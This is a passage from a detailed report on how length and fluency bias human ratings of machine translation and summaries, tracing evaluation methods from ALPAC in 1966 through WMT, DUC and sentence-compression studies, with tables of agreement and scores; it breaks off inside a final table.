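# Length and fluency biases in human evaluation of summarization and machine translation

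## What raters judge, and how length and fluency can mislead them

Length bias and fluency bias are faults in how people rate machine-written text. A rater may favour one text because it is longer or reads more smoothly, although it is no more accurate or useful than the other. Researchers encountered both biases before today's chatbots appeared, in machine translation and in automatic summarization, often of news articles. Both fields use people's ratings to rank systems, so a biased rating can lead to a worse system being ranked above a better one.

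### Why people do the rating

A sentence has many good translations and an article has many good summaries, so nobody can list them all. Researchers instead compare machine output with a reference, which is a translation or summary written by a person. Automatic metrics rely on these references. BLEU, the best-known metric, dates from 2002 and counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with one or more references. This takes very little computation, but it measures only resemblance, so a correct translation can score badly if it uses different words, and a wrong one can score well if it uses nearly the same words.

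Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Evaluation Briefs* that, since the early experiments, the field has treated human judgment as the ideal and metrics as a necessary stand-in. The U in the name of the metric BLEU stands for "understudy". Estrella, Popescu-Belis and King explain in *A New Method for the Study of Correlations between MT Evaluation Metrics* that anyone who proposes a metric has to show that its scores track quality as human users perceive it. But if raters overrate long or smooth texts, a metric that agrees with them closely will too. So will a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which output people prefer, and then use to train another model.

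Large language models now do some of this rating. They rank whole translation systems well but are much weaker at finding individual mistakes. In a 2025 shared task, a public contest on common data, the best automatic raters reached 9 to 13% on F1, compared with 47% for human annotators (*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, 2026). F1 is high only if a rater finds most of the errors and marks little else. Since 47% is also far from perfect, people are the standard mostly because there is no better one. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) call human judgments the most reliable method available, but add that they are slow and expensive and that researchers have not agreed on how to collect them.

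### Adequacy and fluency

Suppose that a German medicine leaflet contains the sentence *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen ein*, and that two systems translate it:

- "Take the tablets before meals."
- "Please to not take tablets before the eating."

Adequacy is how much of the meaning of the source text (or of a human reference translation) a translation conveys. Fluency is how well-formed and natural a text is in its own language, whatever it means. Suppose a German sentence tells a patient not to take tablets before eating. The translation "Take the tablets before meals" is flawless English but reverses the instruction, so it is high in fluency and low in adequacy. A clumsy translation that gets the instruction right is high in adequacy and low in fluency.

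A misleading translation reads well but gives the reader the wrong meaning, and it does more harm than its share of wrong words suggests. The fluent sentence still mentions taking the tablets and the meals, and omits only "not", so a rater who judges how much of the meaning got across might give it a decent mark. It also gives the patient no warning, whereas someone who reads "before the eating" can at least tell that a machine or a hurried translator produced the text.

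### Coverage and faithfulness

A summary has to leave things out, which makes its relation to the source more complicated. Take an invented local news article of six sentences, each making one point, in order of importance:

1. The council will close the Mill Street bridge in March.
2. Inspectors found cracks in its supports.
3. Repairs will take about eight months.
4. The repairs will cost £4 million.
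5. Buses will run along Station Road in the meantime.
6. A cycling group wants a temporary footbridge.

Here are two summaries of it:

- "The council will close the Mill Street bridge in March after a lorry damaged its supports. Repairs will take about eight weeks."
- "Bridge of Mill Street closing by council in March. Inspectors has found crack in supports. Repair needing about eight months."

Coverage is how much of the source's important information a summary contains. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything the summary states. The clumsy summary covers three points and is faithful. The smooth one mentions the same three points but is unfaithful, because it adds a lorry that isn't in the source and changes months to weeks. A strict rater would count only one of its points as covered.

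*OpeNLGauge* (2025), a method for scoring generated text, calls faithfulness "consistency" and treats "accuracy" as largely the same thing. Definitions of coverage vary more. In the rater instructions for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), coverage includes a penalty for gratuitous small details. *OpeNLGauge* puts that penalty under a separate quality, relevance, which means including all the important information and nothing else. This report uses the narrower definition of coverage, without the penalty, so a summary can never lose coverage by being too long.

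### Ways of asking

The oldest way to collect judgments is a rating scale, which has a few labelled steps (often five) or a slider. Raters often use a separate scale for each quality. A pairwise comparison is simpler for the rater, who sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins against another system or a reference. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) cites an experiment by Belz and Kow in which preferences revealed differences between systems better than a rating scale did and varied less from rater to rater.

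When raters only choose the output they prefer, the researcher doesn't learn why. If a rater prefers "Take the tablets before meals", the rater may simply have liked the English, or may have believed the meaning was right because the sentence read well. The second case is fluency bias, a higher rating for meaning or overall quality that is due only to how well the text reads. Separate scales for fluency and meaning should expose this bias, provided that raters keep the two questions apart. They do so better when each question is a separate task, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, but this means paying for several rounds of rating.

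Other designs replace general impressions with more specific tasks. Raters can mark each incorrect span of a translation and grade it as major or minor, as professional translators did for the 2024 shared task that *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) draws on. The lost "not" would then count as one major error, however good the rest of the sentence is. Researchers can also ask people to use the output, for example to answer questions about it. A patient who has read the fluent leaflet will say that the tablets should be taken before lunch, and that wrong answer reveals the translation error.

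### Raters who see the source and raters who do not

A rater who knows no German can judge the fluency of both leaflet sentences but not their adequacy. "Take the tablets before meals" is a sensible instruction for a leaflet, and nothing in it shows that a "not" is missing. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that fluency is mainly a property of the output, while adequacy is a relation between the output and its source, so nobody can judge adequacy from the output alone.

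Such a rater may still catch a translation that contradicts itself or makes no sense. But this only tests whether the translation is plausible, and a fluent mistranslation can pass. If the rater is asked to score meaning anyway, they have to guess, and the quality of the English is the most obvious clue, so even a careful rater can show fluency bias.

Ideally, a bilingual rater would check the translation against the source, but bilingual raters are harder to find and cost more, so evaluations commonly give a monolingual rater a reference translation instead. Under the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002), raters of Arabic and Chinese news translated into English score fluency first, before seeing a reference. They then score adequacy against a human translation, which the specification calls a "proxy" for the source. If the reference reads "Do not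 take the tablets before eating," anyone who reads English can spot a translation that reverses the instruction.

A reference translation can also mislead raters, because it is only one translator's version. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the source leaves open whose proposal it was. If the human translator chose Mohan, a machine translation that correctly keeps the ambiguity looks wrong when compared with the reference. It is unclear how much references sway human raters. Gain and colleagues cite two studies on this. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) found that monolingual raters can be biased towards the reference they are shown, but Ma and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question and found no significant effect under their own conditions. Some evaluations give bilingual raters both the source and a reference, so they can check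 one against the other, though they may not do so.

Raters of summaries can usually read the source language, but they may not have time to check the summary against the source. They can again judge fluency from the output alone, and *HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, shows raters only the summary when they score clarity and fluency. To judge faithfulness they need the article, because a rater who has not read it cannot know that there was no lorry. Checking every statement against a long report or a whole book takes hours, and a rater who skims is in much the same position as the rater who cannot read German.

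### Length effect, length bias and the wish for more information

Length is a bigger problem when evaluating summaries than translations, because an article does not fix the length of its summary the way a source sentence roughly fixes the length of its translation. Three more summaries of the bridge article, all fluent and faithful, illustrate the problem.

- Short: "The council will close the Mill Street bridge in March because inspectors found cracks in its supports."
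- Full: "The council will close the Mill Street bridge in March because inspectors found cracks in its supports. Repairs will take about eight months and cost £4 million, and buses will run along Station Road in the meantime."
- Padded: "The council has announced that it will be closing the Mill Street bridge in the month of March. The decision to close it comes because inspectors found that there were cracks in the supports of the bridge."

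| Summary | Words | Points covered (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 17 | 2 |
| Full | 37 | 5 |
| Padded | 37 | 2 |

The full summary covers more points than the short one, as expected from its length. Adding a true sentence from the article can add a point but cannot remove one, so coverage never falls as a summary gets longer. Even a program that copies sentences from this article at random would cover two points with two sentences and five with five, the same counts as the short and full summaries. Skill shows only in which points a summary contains. The short summary has the two most important points, which two randomly chosen sentences would cover one time in fifteen. The full summary has the top five, which five randomly chosen sentences would cover one time in six. The more room a summary has, the less its coverage reveals about selection. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How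 to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, raise the same problem for human ratings. When people favour the system with longer summaries, the cause may be better selection or simply more room.

Suppose 100 raters compare the short summary with the full one and 75 choose the full one, a win rate of 75%. This is a length effect, meaning any measured association between a text's length and its rating. Whether the raters erred depends on what the summary was for. If it is meant to replace the article, readers need the three extra points, and the preference is legitimate. If it is an alert on a driver's phone, the cost of the repairs and the route of the buses are clutter. Length bias is the part of a length effect that the text's stated purpose does not justify. If nobody stated a purpose, we cannot tell from the votes alone how much of the effect is bias.

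The padded summary allows a cleaner test because its extra 20 words add nothing that either reader wants. If raters still choose it over the short one more often than not, that looks like bias for almost any purpose. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes this test for language models that act as raters, but notes that lengthening a text may also change its style or fluency, which could affect the vote. Comparing outputs that naturally differ in length avoids the rewriting, but then it is hard to be sure that they are equally good in other respects. Ordinary users' votes are even harder to interpret. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects votes between chatbot answers, acknowledges that a taste for longer and more confident answers is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

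Without a target length, the question "which summary is better?" has no single right answer. In *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022), raters chose the more useful summary twice, once for previewing an article and once for replacing it, and the instructions told them the two answers could differ. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) notes that some users want a short summary while others want more information, and recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

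A length control is any step that keeps length from deciding a comparison, such as a fixed limit, an instruction to raters or a statistical adjustment. A limit of 20 words rules out the full summary, and a limit of 40 makes the short one look wasteful, so setting the limit means choosing between the driver and the reader who wants the whole story. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, raters instead imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and judge which made better use of it. The short bridge summary then has a fair chance against the full one, and the padded one has very little. But this comparison doesn't account for how long a summary the reader wanted.

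## Separate scores for meaning and fluency in machine translation, 1966 to 2017

Translation researchers were already scoring meaning and readability separately in 1966. That year the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences published its report on machine translation. The committee had paid the psychologist John Carroll to find a reliable way to measure translation quality.

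### Carroll's experiment for ALPAC

Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, compared six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines. He reasoned that a translation has to be both intelligible and faithful to the original, and that it could be perfectly intelligible while contradicting the original.

His raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without seeing the original. They then read the original and scored how much information it added to the translation. A 9 on this "informativeness" scale means that the original reverses what the rater had understood from the translation, so a higher score indicates a worse translation. Eighteen of the raters could read Russian. Another eighteen, all Harvard undergraduates who could not, compared the translation with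 a carefully made English version instead of the original. Each rater scored 144 sentences.

Intelligibility is close to fluency but not identical to it. The points near the top of Carroll's scale differ in style and word choice, while the lower points describe how hard a reader has to work to find any idea in the sentence.

The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The informativeness averages put the six translations in almost exactly the reverse order, as expected if the most readable translation is also the most faithful. Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would be enough for practical purposes.

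His tables include an example in which intelligibility scores alone would have ranked a wrong translation above a correct one. The Russian sentence means that far from every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", wrongly implies that no machine may be called one. The undergraduates gave it 8.33 for intelligibility and, after seeing the careful version, 5.67 for informativeness, where a lower score is better. One machine translation, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", is worse English but gets the meaning right. It scored 7.00 for intelligibility and 2.00 for informativeness.

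It is not clear how common such sentences were. The shorter account in the committee's report, ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), mentions only "a few particular sentences" where the two scores give different information. But in the journal article, Carroll writes that the scores for numerous sentences departed from the usual pattern. He advised collecting both scores in case a particular translator or program turned out to be unfaithful.

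Carroll also assumed that intelligibility ratings rose with the length of the translated sentence, but he did not correct for this because he regarded a translation's length relative to the original as part of its quality.

### The ARPA evaluations

In the early 1990s, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began evaluating the translation systems it funded. In 1992 it asked panels of professional translators to grade the output with a scheme adapted from the one the US government used for human translators. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that the organisers gave up the panels because it was hard to book enough experts for a week and harder to get them to agree.

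The organisers replaced the panels with smaller tasks that required raters to know only English. For adequacy, the organisers cut a professional translation into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and raters judged how much of each fragment's information appeared in the machine output. For fluency, the same raters judged whether each sentence of the output read like good English, without seeing the professional translation. The raters also answered multiple-choice questions about the content. In January 1994, thirty raters produced 6,744 fluency judgments and 13,316 adequacy judgments, which the organisers converted to scores between 0 and 1.

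How the systems compared sometimes depended on the measure, which a single score would not have shown. IBM's statistical system CANDIDE came close to the best French-to-English system in fluency (0.524 against 0.554) but was well behind it in adequacy (0.638 against 0.786). Among the three automatic Japanese-to-English systems, LINGSTAT had the lowest fluency (0.114) and the lowest adequacy (0.147), yet its readers answered the most questions correctly (51%). That result rests on only 120 answers per system, so it may be partly luck.

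In that round each rater saw the same passages three times, once for each task. White and colleagues worried about "halo effects", in which a rater remembers that a text did well on one task and scores it generously on the next. From August 1994 they gave each rater different texts for each task. Raters could no longer carry an impression from scoring a text's fluency into scoring its adequacy, but fluent English could still sway their adequacy scores.

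### The five-point scales

The Linguistic Data Consortium wrote the five-point scales that became standard. It developed them for the annual evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute.

| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
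| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

The fluency and adequacy labels are not fully independent. A fluency score of 1 means "incomprehensible", and a translation that readers cannot understand can hardly score above 2 for adequacy.

The adequacy labels have a different problem, because they measure how much of the meaning a translation keeps. In 2010, Michael Denkowski and Alon Lavie asked whether a rater should mark "most" or "none" when a single wrong negation reverses the meaning of a long sentence, as the lost "not" did in the medicine leaflet. The scale doesn't specify which label applies. Martindale and Carpuat returned to this problem when they re-examined the adequacy score for neural systems.

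### The workshops of 2006 and 2007

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) ran a yearly contest between translation systems. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006), written by the organisers, describes the 2006 contest, in which volunteers spent 180 hours scoring systems for six language pairs on fluency and adequacy. Many of the volunteers seemed to use the scales simply to rank the translations against each other.

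The next year the organisers tested the scales. For *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) recruited more than 100 judges, who spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments. These included about 17,800 scores each for adequacy and fluency. The judges also ranked up to five translations of the same sentence from best to worst and, in a separate task, ranked translations of a highlighted phrase. Some items went to several judges, and each judge saw a tenth of their items twice.

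The organisers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Kappa measures agreement between judges, corrected for chance. It equals (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is how often two judgments match and P(E) is how often they would match by chance. Two judges gave the same fluency score 40% of the time. With five possible scores, they would match 20% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

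| Task | Kappa between judges | Kappa of a judge with themselves | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Adequacy score | 0.226 | 0.468 | (included above) |
| Ranking sentences | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking phrases | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds |

Callison-Burch and colleagues blamed the lack of guidance. The judges had no instructions on how to quantify meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separate "good" from "non-native" English, so they made up their own rules. The organisers also found that adequacy and fluency scores were highly correlated, and wrote that "the distinction might be false". They recommended replacing both scales with ranking.

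The case for ranking was weaker than the organisers made it sound. They call agreement on sentence ranking "moderate", but in the classification they cite, moderate agreement starts above 0.40, and 0.373 is only "fair", the same class as the two scales. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, a talk on the same results, also put the threshold for concern at 0.4. Part of the gap in agreement comes from the format, since kappa rose to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy when the organisers converted the five-point scores into better, worse or equal. The timing comparison is not quite fair either, because the 26 seconds covered two answers and the 20 seconds only one.

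### Two explanations for the correlation

If adequacy and fluency scores always rise and fall together, the two qualities may themselves go together, in which case collecting only one score would be enough and would save money. Alternatively, judges may form one impression and record it twice, because of fluency bias or its reverse, which would be a reason to repair the procedure.

The correlation in the 2007 paper cannot distinguish between them, because it compares rankings of whole systems. For each language pair and type of text, the organisers ranked the systems by average adequacy and by average fluency, then computed how similar the two rankings were, with 1 meaning identical. Across twelve such tests, the correlation ranges from 0.714 to 1.000 and averages 0.89. In German-to-English news, for example, the two rankings of five systems differ only in that Edinburgh and Catalonia swap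 second and third place, which gives a correlation of 0.9.

With five to eight systems per test, one very weak system can produce much of the correlation between meaning and fluency scores. Saarland University's system came last on both scores in nine of the ten tests it entered. A system that bad will be last by almost any measure, so the correlation would be high even if judges kept the two questions perfectly separate. The correlation also doesn't show how the two scores compared on individual sentences. Carroll's two scores also agreed on average, but they sometimes differed on individual sentences.

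The 2007 WMT design did little to prevent a halo effect between adequacy and fluency scores. Judges gave both scores to the same translations, with the reference on the screen. The Linguistic Data Consortium's procedure had made raters score fluency before they saw the reference, and ARPA had used different texts for the two tasks. WMT kept the scales but dropped both precautions. A direct test would have had one group of judges score adequacy and another score fluency, to see whether the correlation fell.

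But the halo effect can't be the full explanation. Carroll's undergraduates scored both qualities of the same sentences, and they still marked down the fluent automaton sentence when they saw the correct translation. Raters can evidently separate the two qualities when the difference is obvious and they have a reference to check against.

Denkowski and Lavie, in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, offer a simpler reason for much of the correlation, based on two effects that are not rater mistakes. People have trouble drawing any meaning from a badly disfluent translation, so they give it a low adequacy score, which is fair because a text too garbled to understand has not conveyed its meaning to that reader. A translation that conveys the full meaning also has to be nearly fluent, because in many languages a small change in word order or word endings alters the sense.

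This argument explains why bad English goes with low adequacy, but not why good English should go with the right meaning. A separate adequacy score is meant to catch fluent translations that are misleading. One score was probably enough to rank most 2007 systems sensibly, but that did not guarantee it would be enough for later systems that produced better English.

### Ranking, 2008 to 2016

NIST simplified its evaluation by dropping fluency and scoring only adequacy, on a finer seven-point scale. WMT instead used ranking as its official method from 2008 to 2016. In 2007, it had told annotators to rank translations "from Best to Worst", with ties allowed, but had not said what made one translation better than another.

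A ranking doesn't show whether the judge missed an error or liked the better English. In 2007, judges ranked some sentences and scored others, so the ranking of systems can be compared with each score. The published correlations with ranking average 0.83 for fluency and 0.79 for adequacy, and fluency was closer in nine of the twelve tests. With so few systems per test, this difference could easily be chance, but it is a concern because ranking was meant to stand in for both scores.

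Agreement between judges did not improve with practice. Kappa was 0.37 in 2007 and 2008 and fell to 0.32 in 2009, a drop Denkowski and Lavie attribute to a growing number of similar systems. To show why judges struggled, they compare a translation that has all the content words right but lacks several function words with one that wrongly negates the main verb. Deciding which is worse means choosing between fluency and adequacy, and judges repeatedly had to do this without guidance. When two judges gave opposite answers, the organisers could not average them as they could have averaged two scores.

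In 2009, WMT tried a two-step design. One person corrected a machine translation until it was fully fluent, without seeing the reference. Another person then judged whether the corrected sentence meant the same as the reference. Since every sentence the second person saw should have been fluent, clumsy English could no longer lower the judgment of meaning, and a fluent mistranslation would get no credit for its fluency. Ranking remained the official measure.

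### Direct assessment

Yvette Graham and colleagues brought numerical scores back with direct assessment, in which a judge rates one translation at a time on a 100-point scale. To make strict and lenient judges comparable, the organisers standardize the scores of each judge:

z = (x − m) / s

The standardized score is (x − m)/s, where x is the judge's score, m is that judge's average, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the judge's scores spread. Suppose a strict judge averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and gives a translation 60. A lenient judge averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and gives it 80. Both scores become 1. Callison-Burch and colleagues had already normalized their five-point scores judge by judge, but a 100-point scale allows finer distinctions. In 2017 direct assessment of adequacy became WMT's official measure.

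After nine years, judges were again asked about meaning, and organisers could again average their answers. Smooth English was no longer an accepted reason to prefer a translation, as it could be in a ranking.

However, standardizing does not remove fluency bias, because it corrects only for differences between judges, and judges share this bias. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to the adequacy score of every translation that reads well, and half of the translations do. The judge's average rises by 5 points. Subtracting the average therefore takes an extra 5 points from every score, and the fluent translations are still 10 points too high relative to the rest.

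Because adequacy was the only official score, a system that produced broken sentences that readers would distrust could get the same middling score as one that produced fluent sentences that misled them. This remained true until professional translators began marking individual errors.

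## Fixed lengths in summarization research, and comparisons without them, 2001 to 2019

Organizers of a summarization contest have to set a length for the summaries or let it vary by system, a choice that organizers of translation contests don't face. In 2001 NIST began a yearly contest in summarizing news, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), and gave every system the same word limit. Most researchers kept to such limits until about 2015.

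### A common word limit

In 2001, systems wrote summaries of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, each covering about ten news articles. In 2002, the limits were 10, 50, 100 and 200 words (Over and Liggett, 2002, *Introduction to DUC-2002*). NIST's main score was coverage. A person wrote a reference summary to the same limit, and NIST divided it into clauses. An assessor then judged how much of each clause's meaning the system's summary expressed, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. The coverage score was the average over the clauses.

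One person's summary of ten articles is a narrow standard for what matters in them. In 2002, assessors found none of the content of 62% of the reference clauses in the summaries they judged. Even for summaries written by another person, the figure was about 42%.

Nenkova (2005), in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*, compared the four word limits used in 2001 and found that coverage scores rose significantly with summary length, even though the reference summaries grew too. A likely reason is that two 50-word summaries of the same articles can easily pick different facts, while two 400-word summaries have room for many of the same ones. Nenkova concluded that evaluators must control for length when they compare coverage scores.

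Her figures for 2002 show how comparing summaries of different lengths can mislead. At 50 words, system 28 had a coverage of 0.21 and system 20 only 0.12. At 200 words, system 20 also reached 0.21. If system 28 had submitted only 50-word summaries and system 20 only 200-word ones, the two would have looked equally good.

*DUC in context* (Over, Dang and Harman, 2007) reports that when all the systems wrote to the same limit, changing the limit NIST set made little difference to how they compared with each other. But shorter limits made the scores noisier. In the 2001 data, the automatic systems as a group differed significantly from NIST's simple baselines, such as copying the start of the newest article, only at 200 and 400 words.

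NIST also tried rewarding summaries that came in under the limit. In 2002 it calculated a second, length-adjusted score:

adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

Brevity is the unused share of the word limit, so a 60-word summary with a limit of 100 has a brevity of 0.4. Over and Liggett thought the adjustment seemed to work because it rewarded shorter summaries, but added that how large the reward should be depends on the application.

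The reward for brevity was too large relative to the systems' coverage scores. The best system for single articles had an average coverage of 0.39, which gives 0.26 after adjustment if its summaries used all 100 words. An empty summary has a coverage of 0 and a brevity of 1, so it would have scored 0.33. The two systems that Over and Liggett single out as gaining from the adjustment had the lowest coverage, 0.08 and 0.06.

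From 2005 NIST gave no bonus for brevity. The main task had a limit of 250 words, and NIST cut off anything beyond it. Every team therefore had a reason to use the whole allowance, which kept lengths similar.

### Readability and responsiveness

DUC assessors scored language separately from content. By 2005 they answered five questions about each summary, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good):

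- Is it grammatical?
- Does it avoid repetition?
- Is it clear who or what each pronoun and noun refers to?
- Does it stay focused?
- Is it well organised?

The 2005 task was to answer a complex question from 25 to 50 news articles. Assessors judged content by scoring responsiveness, which was how much of the summary's information helped to answer the question. They compared all the summaries for a question with each other instead of with a reference. In earlier years, responsiveness had also covered readability. Dang (2005) explains in *Overview of DUC 2005* that NIST needed an inexpensive measure of content alone, so it told assessors to penalise poor writing only where it reduced the information conveyed.

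This instruction seems to have worked at first. NIST's baseline returned the first 250 words of the newest article, so its summaries were written by a journalist but often didn't answer the question. It ranked first among 32 automatic systems on four of the five language questions, but 29th on responsiveness. The system that ranked first on responsiveness was last on grammar. Both results would be unlikely if good English had raised the assessors' content scores by much.

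### Language in the content scores

In 2006 NIST collected separate scores for content responsiveness and overall responsiveness. Assessors scored content first. After finishing all their questions, they gave each summary an overall score, a "gut" reaction to its content and readability together. Conroy and Dang (2008), in *Mind the Gap*, analysed the scores from 2005 to 2007, which cover 145 questions. The overall scores of automatic systems were generally much lower than their content scores. Poor readability could lower the overall score of an informative summary, and very good readability sometimes raised the score of a less informative one.

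Conroy and Dang also calculated how closely each system's average responsiveness followed its average language scores. These are the correlations for three of the five language questions, with the human summarizers left out:

| Score | Grammar | Focus | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, 2005 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Content, 2006 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Overall, 2006 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
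| Content, 2007 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The 2007 content scores look more like the 2006 overall scores than the 2006 content scores. NIST had no time to collect overall scores in 2007. Conroy and Dang suspect that the assessors, many of whom had also worked in 2006, let readability influence the only responsiveness score they gave. But the correlations alone don't prove this. As with the translation systems of 2007, the systems with better language may also have had better content.

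Comparing how summaries ended gives more direct evidence. Many systems stopped mid-sentence when they reached the word limit, and people at the 2006 workshop had suggested that assessors penalized this more than the missing words justified. In 2007, 17 systems ended their summaries with a fragment and 15 with a complete sentence.

| Average score | Complete sentence | Fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.24 |
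| Content responsiveness (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.46 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.098 | 0.092 |

ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words, or runs of words, that a summary shares with references. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The differences in grammar and content were statistically significant, but the difference in ROUGE-2 was not. So the assessors gave lower content scores to summaries with about the same word overlap, which is what fluency bias would produce. Teams that finished their sentences may also have built better systems in ways that ROUGE misses, so the unfinished endings may not account for the whole 0.33 points. Still, the word limit that controlled length probably caused the unfinished sentences, which then affected the content scores.

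The "gap" in the paper's title is between ROUGE and the assessors. The best systems had ROUGE scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people, yet assessors rated every system significantly below the people on content. Some of this gap came from another bias, the assessors' preference for their own work. They had written the human summaries, and in 2006 they gave their own an average of 4.96 for content and their colleagues' 4.68.

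Conroy and Dang recommended adding measures of language quality to automatic content scores because this improved the match with the assessors' scores. Adding grammar and focus raised the correlation across systems with the overall scores of 2006 from 0.85 to 0.89, but it did not improve the correlation with that year's content scores. The recommendation makes sense for predicting assessors' scores, but a metric meant to measure content may copy the assessors' fluency bias if it follows this approach.

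### Crowdworkers and the readable baseline

NIST's assessors were professional information analysts, whom few research groups could afford. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) tested whether workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could replace them. The study used eight systems from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC. For each of 44 topics, each system had summarized ten articles in 100 words.

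Two workers judged each summary for 7 cents apiece, and the whole evaluation cost $55. They read the topic and two reference summaries, but not the articles, and gave scores from 1 to 10 for overall quality, linguistic quality and information content. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the submitted work because the worker had spent less than 25 seconds on it.

One of the eight systems, F, was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the newest article. The table compares it with the three systems that the experts rated highest overall. The experts gave no separate score for content.

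| System | Experts: language | Workers: language | Experts: overall | Workers: overall | Workers: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.64 | 7.27 | 5.16 | 7.03 | 7.27 |
| B | 5.27 | 6.97 | 4.84 | 6.78 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.93 | 6.85 | 4.50 | 6.51 | 6.49 |
| F (baseline) | 6.70 | 7.78 | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.56 |

Both groups thought the baseline had the best language. The experts nevertheless placed it sixth of eight overall, significantly below A, B and C. The workers placed it first, though not significantly ahead of those three. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateurs, or is at least easier for them to recognise, and that the workers had trouble separating it from content.

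The workers separated content from language to some extent, since they placed the baseline fourth for content. But they scored its content about the same as C's. The experts preferred C to the baseline overall, even though C's language was much worse, so they must have thought C's content was clearly better.

The workers were also inconsistent. Two workers' overall quality scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between judges explained 44% of the variation in the workers' overall scores, and differences between systems only 5%. For the experts, these figures were 28% and 13%. The experts were somewhat inconsistent too. TAC had received 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both summaries in a pair the same overall score only 53% of the time.

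Lack of expertise may not be the only cause. A TAC expert judged every system on a topic and so saw good and bad answers to the same question, while the average worker judged only about five summaries. Gillick and Liu first tried pairwise comparisons but abandoned them, partly because some workers preferred y to x, z to y, and then x to z. They advised anyone using non-experts to include some summaries that experts had already scored, as a check.

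### Compression rate and ratings

In sentence compression, a system shortens one sentence at a time, usually by deleting words. Researchers in this small field usually let each system decide how much to delete. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Evaluating Sentence Compression*, argued that many published comparisons were invalid for that reason. They measured length with the compression rate:

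compression rate = (words in the shortened sentence / words in the original) × 100

(Strictly, the formula counts tokens, which include punctuation marks.) A lower rate means a shorter sentence. In one example, three people shortened a 31-word sentence about a criminal indictment to 17 or 18 words, a rate of 55 or 58. Each kept different details, and all three versions were acceptable.

To measure the effect of length, Napoles and colleagues took 250 random sentences from a collection of written news and used their own version of a leading deletion system to shorten them to smaller and smaller percentages of their original length. Judges scored each result from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how much of the original meaning it kept. Both scores fell linearly as the percentage fell. A difference of only 5 percentage points could change a score by as much as 0.1.

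That one system might have been at fault, so the researchers also shortened 50 sentences by hand, at rates from below 10 up to 100. The scores for these sentences dropped much more steeply once the rate went below 40. Above about 40, people could often shorten a sentence by choosing cleverly what to delete, but below that they had to sacrifice meaning or grammar.

Most of this length effect is not length bias. A sentence that has lost half its words has usually lost some meaning, and each deletion can break the grammar, so judges are right to mark it down. Researchers are wrong, however, to credit better scores to a better method when the system merely deleted less.

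Napoles and colleagues gave several examples from published work. In one, a system that kept between 45% and 74% of the words had "significantly outperformed" one that kept 35%. In another, the systems kept 65.4% and 60.1% of the words, and the judges read whole shortened documents. Napoles and colleagues say the longer versions would have had 80 more words, but by their own figures (20 sentences of about 24 words) the difference is only about 25. This weakens the second example, but their general complaint still holds.

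Napoles and colleagues then repeated one comparison at equal compression rates. James Clarke and Mirella Lapata had published better scores for their system than for an earlier one by Ryan McDonald, but their system had also kept more words. Napoles and colleagues chose 100 sentences and made their own version of Clarke and Lapata's system match the compression rate of McDonald's.

| Evaluation | System | Compression rate | Meaning | Grammar |
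|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clarke and Lapata | 78.4 | 3.76 | 3.53 |
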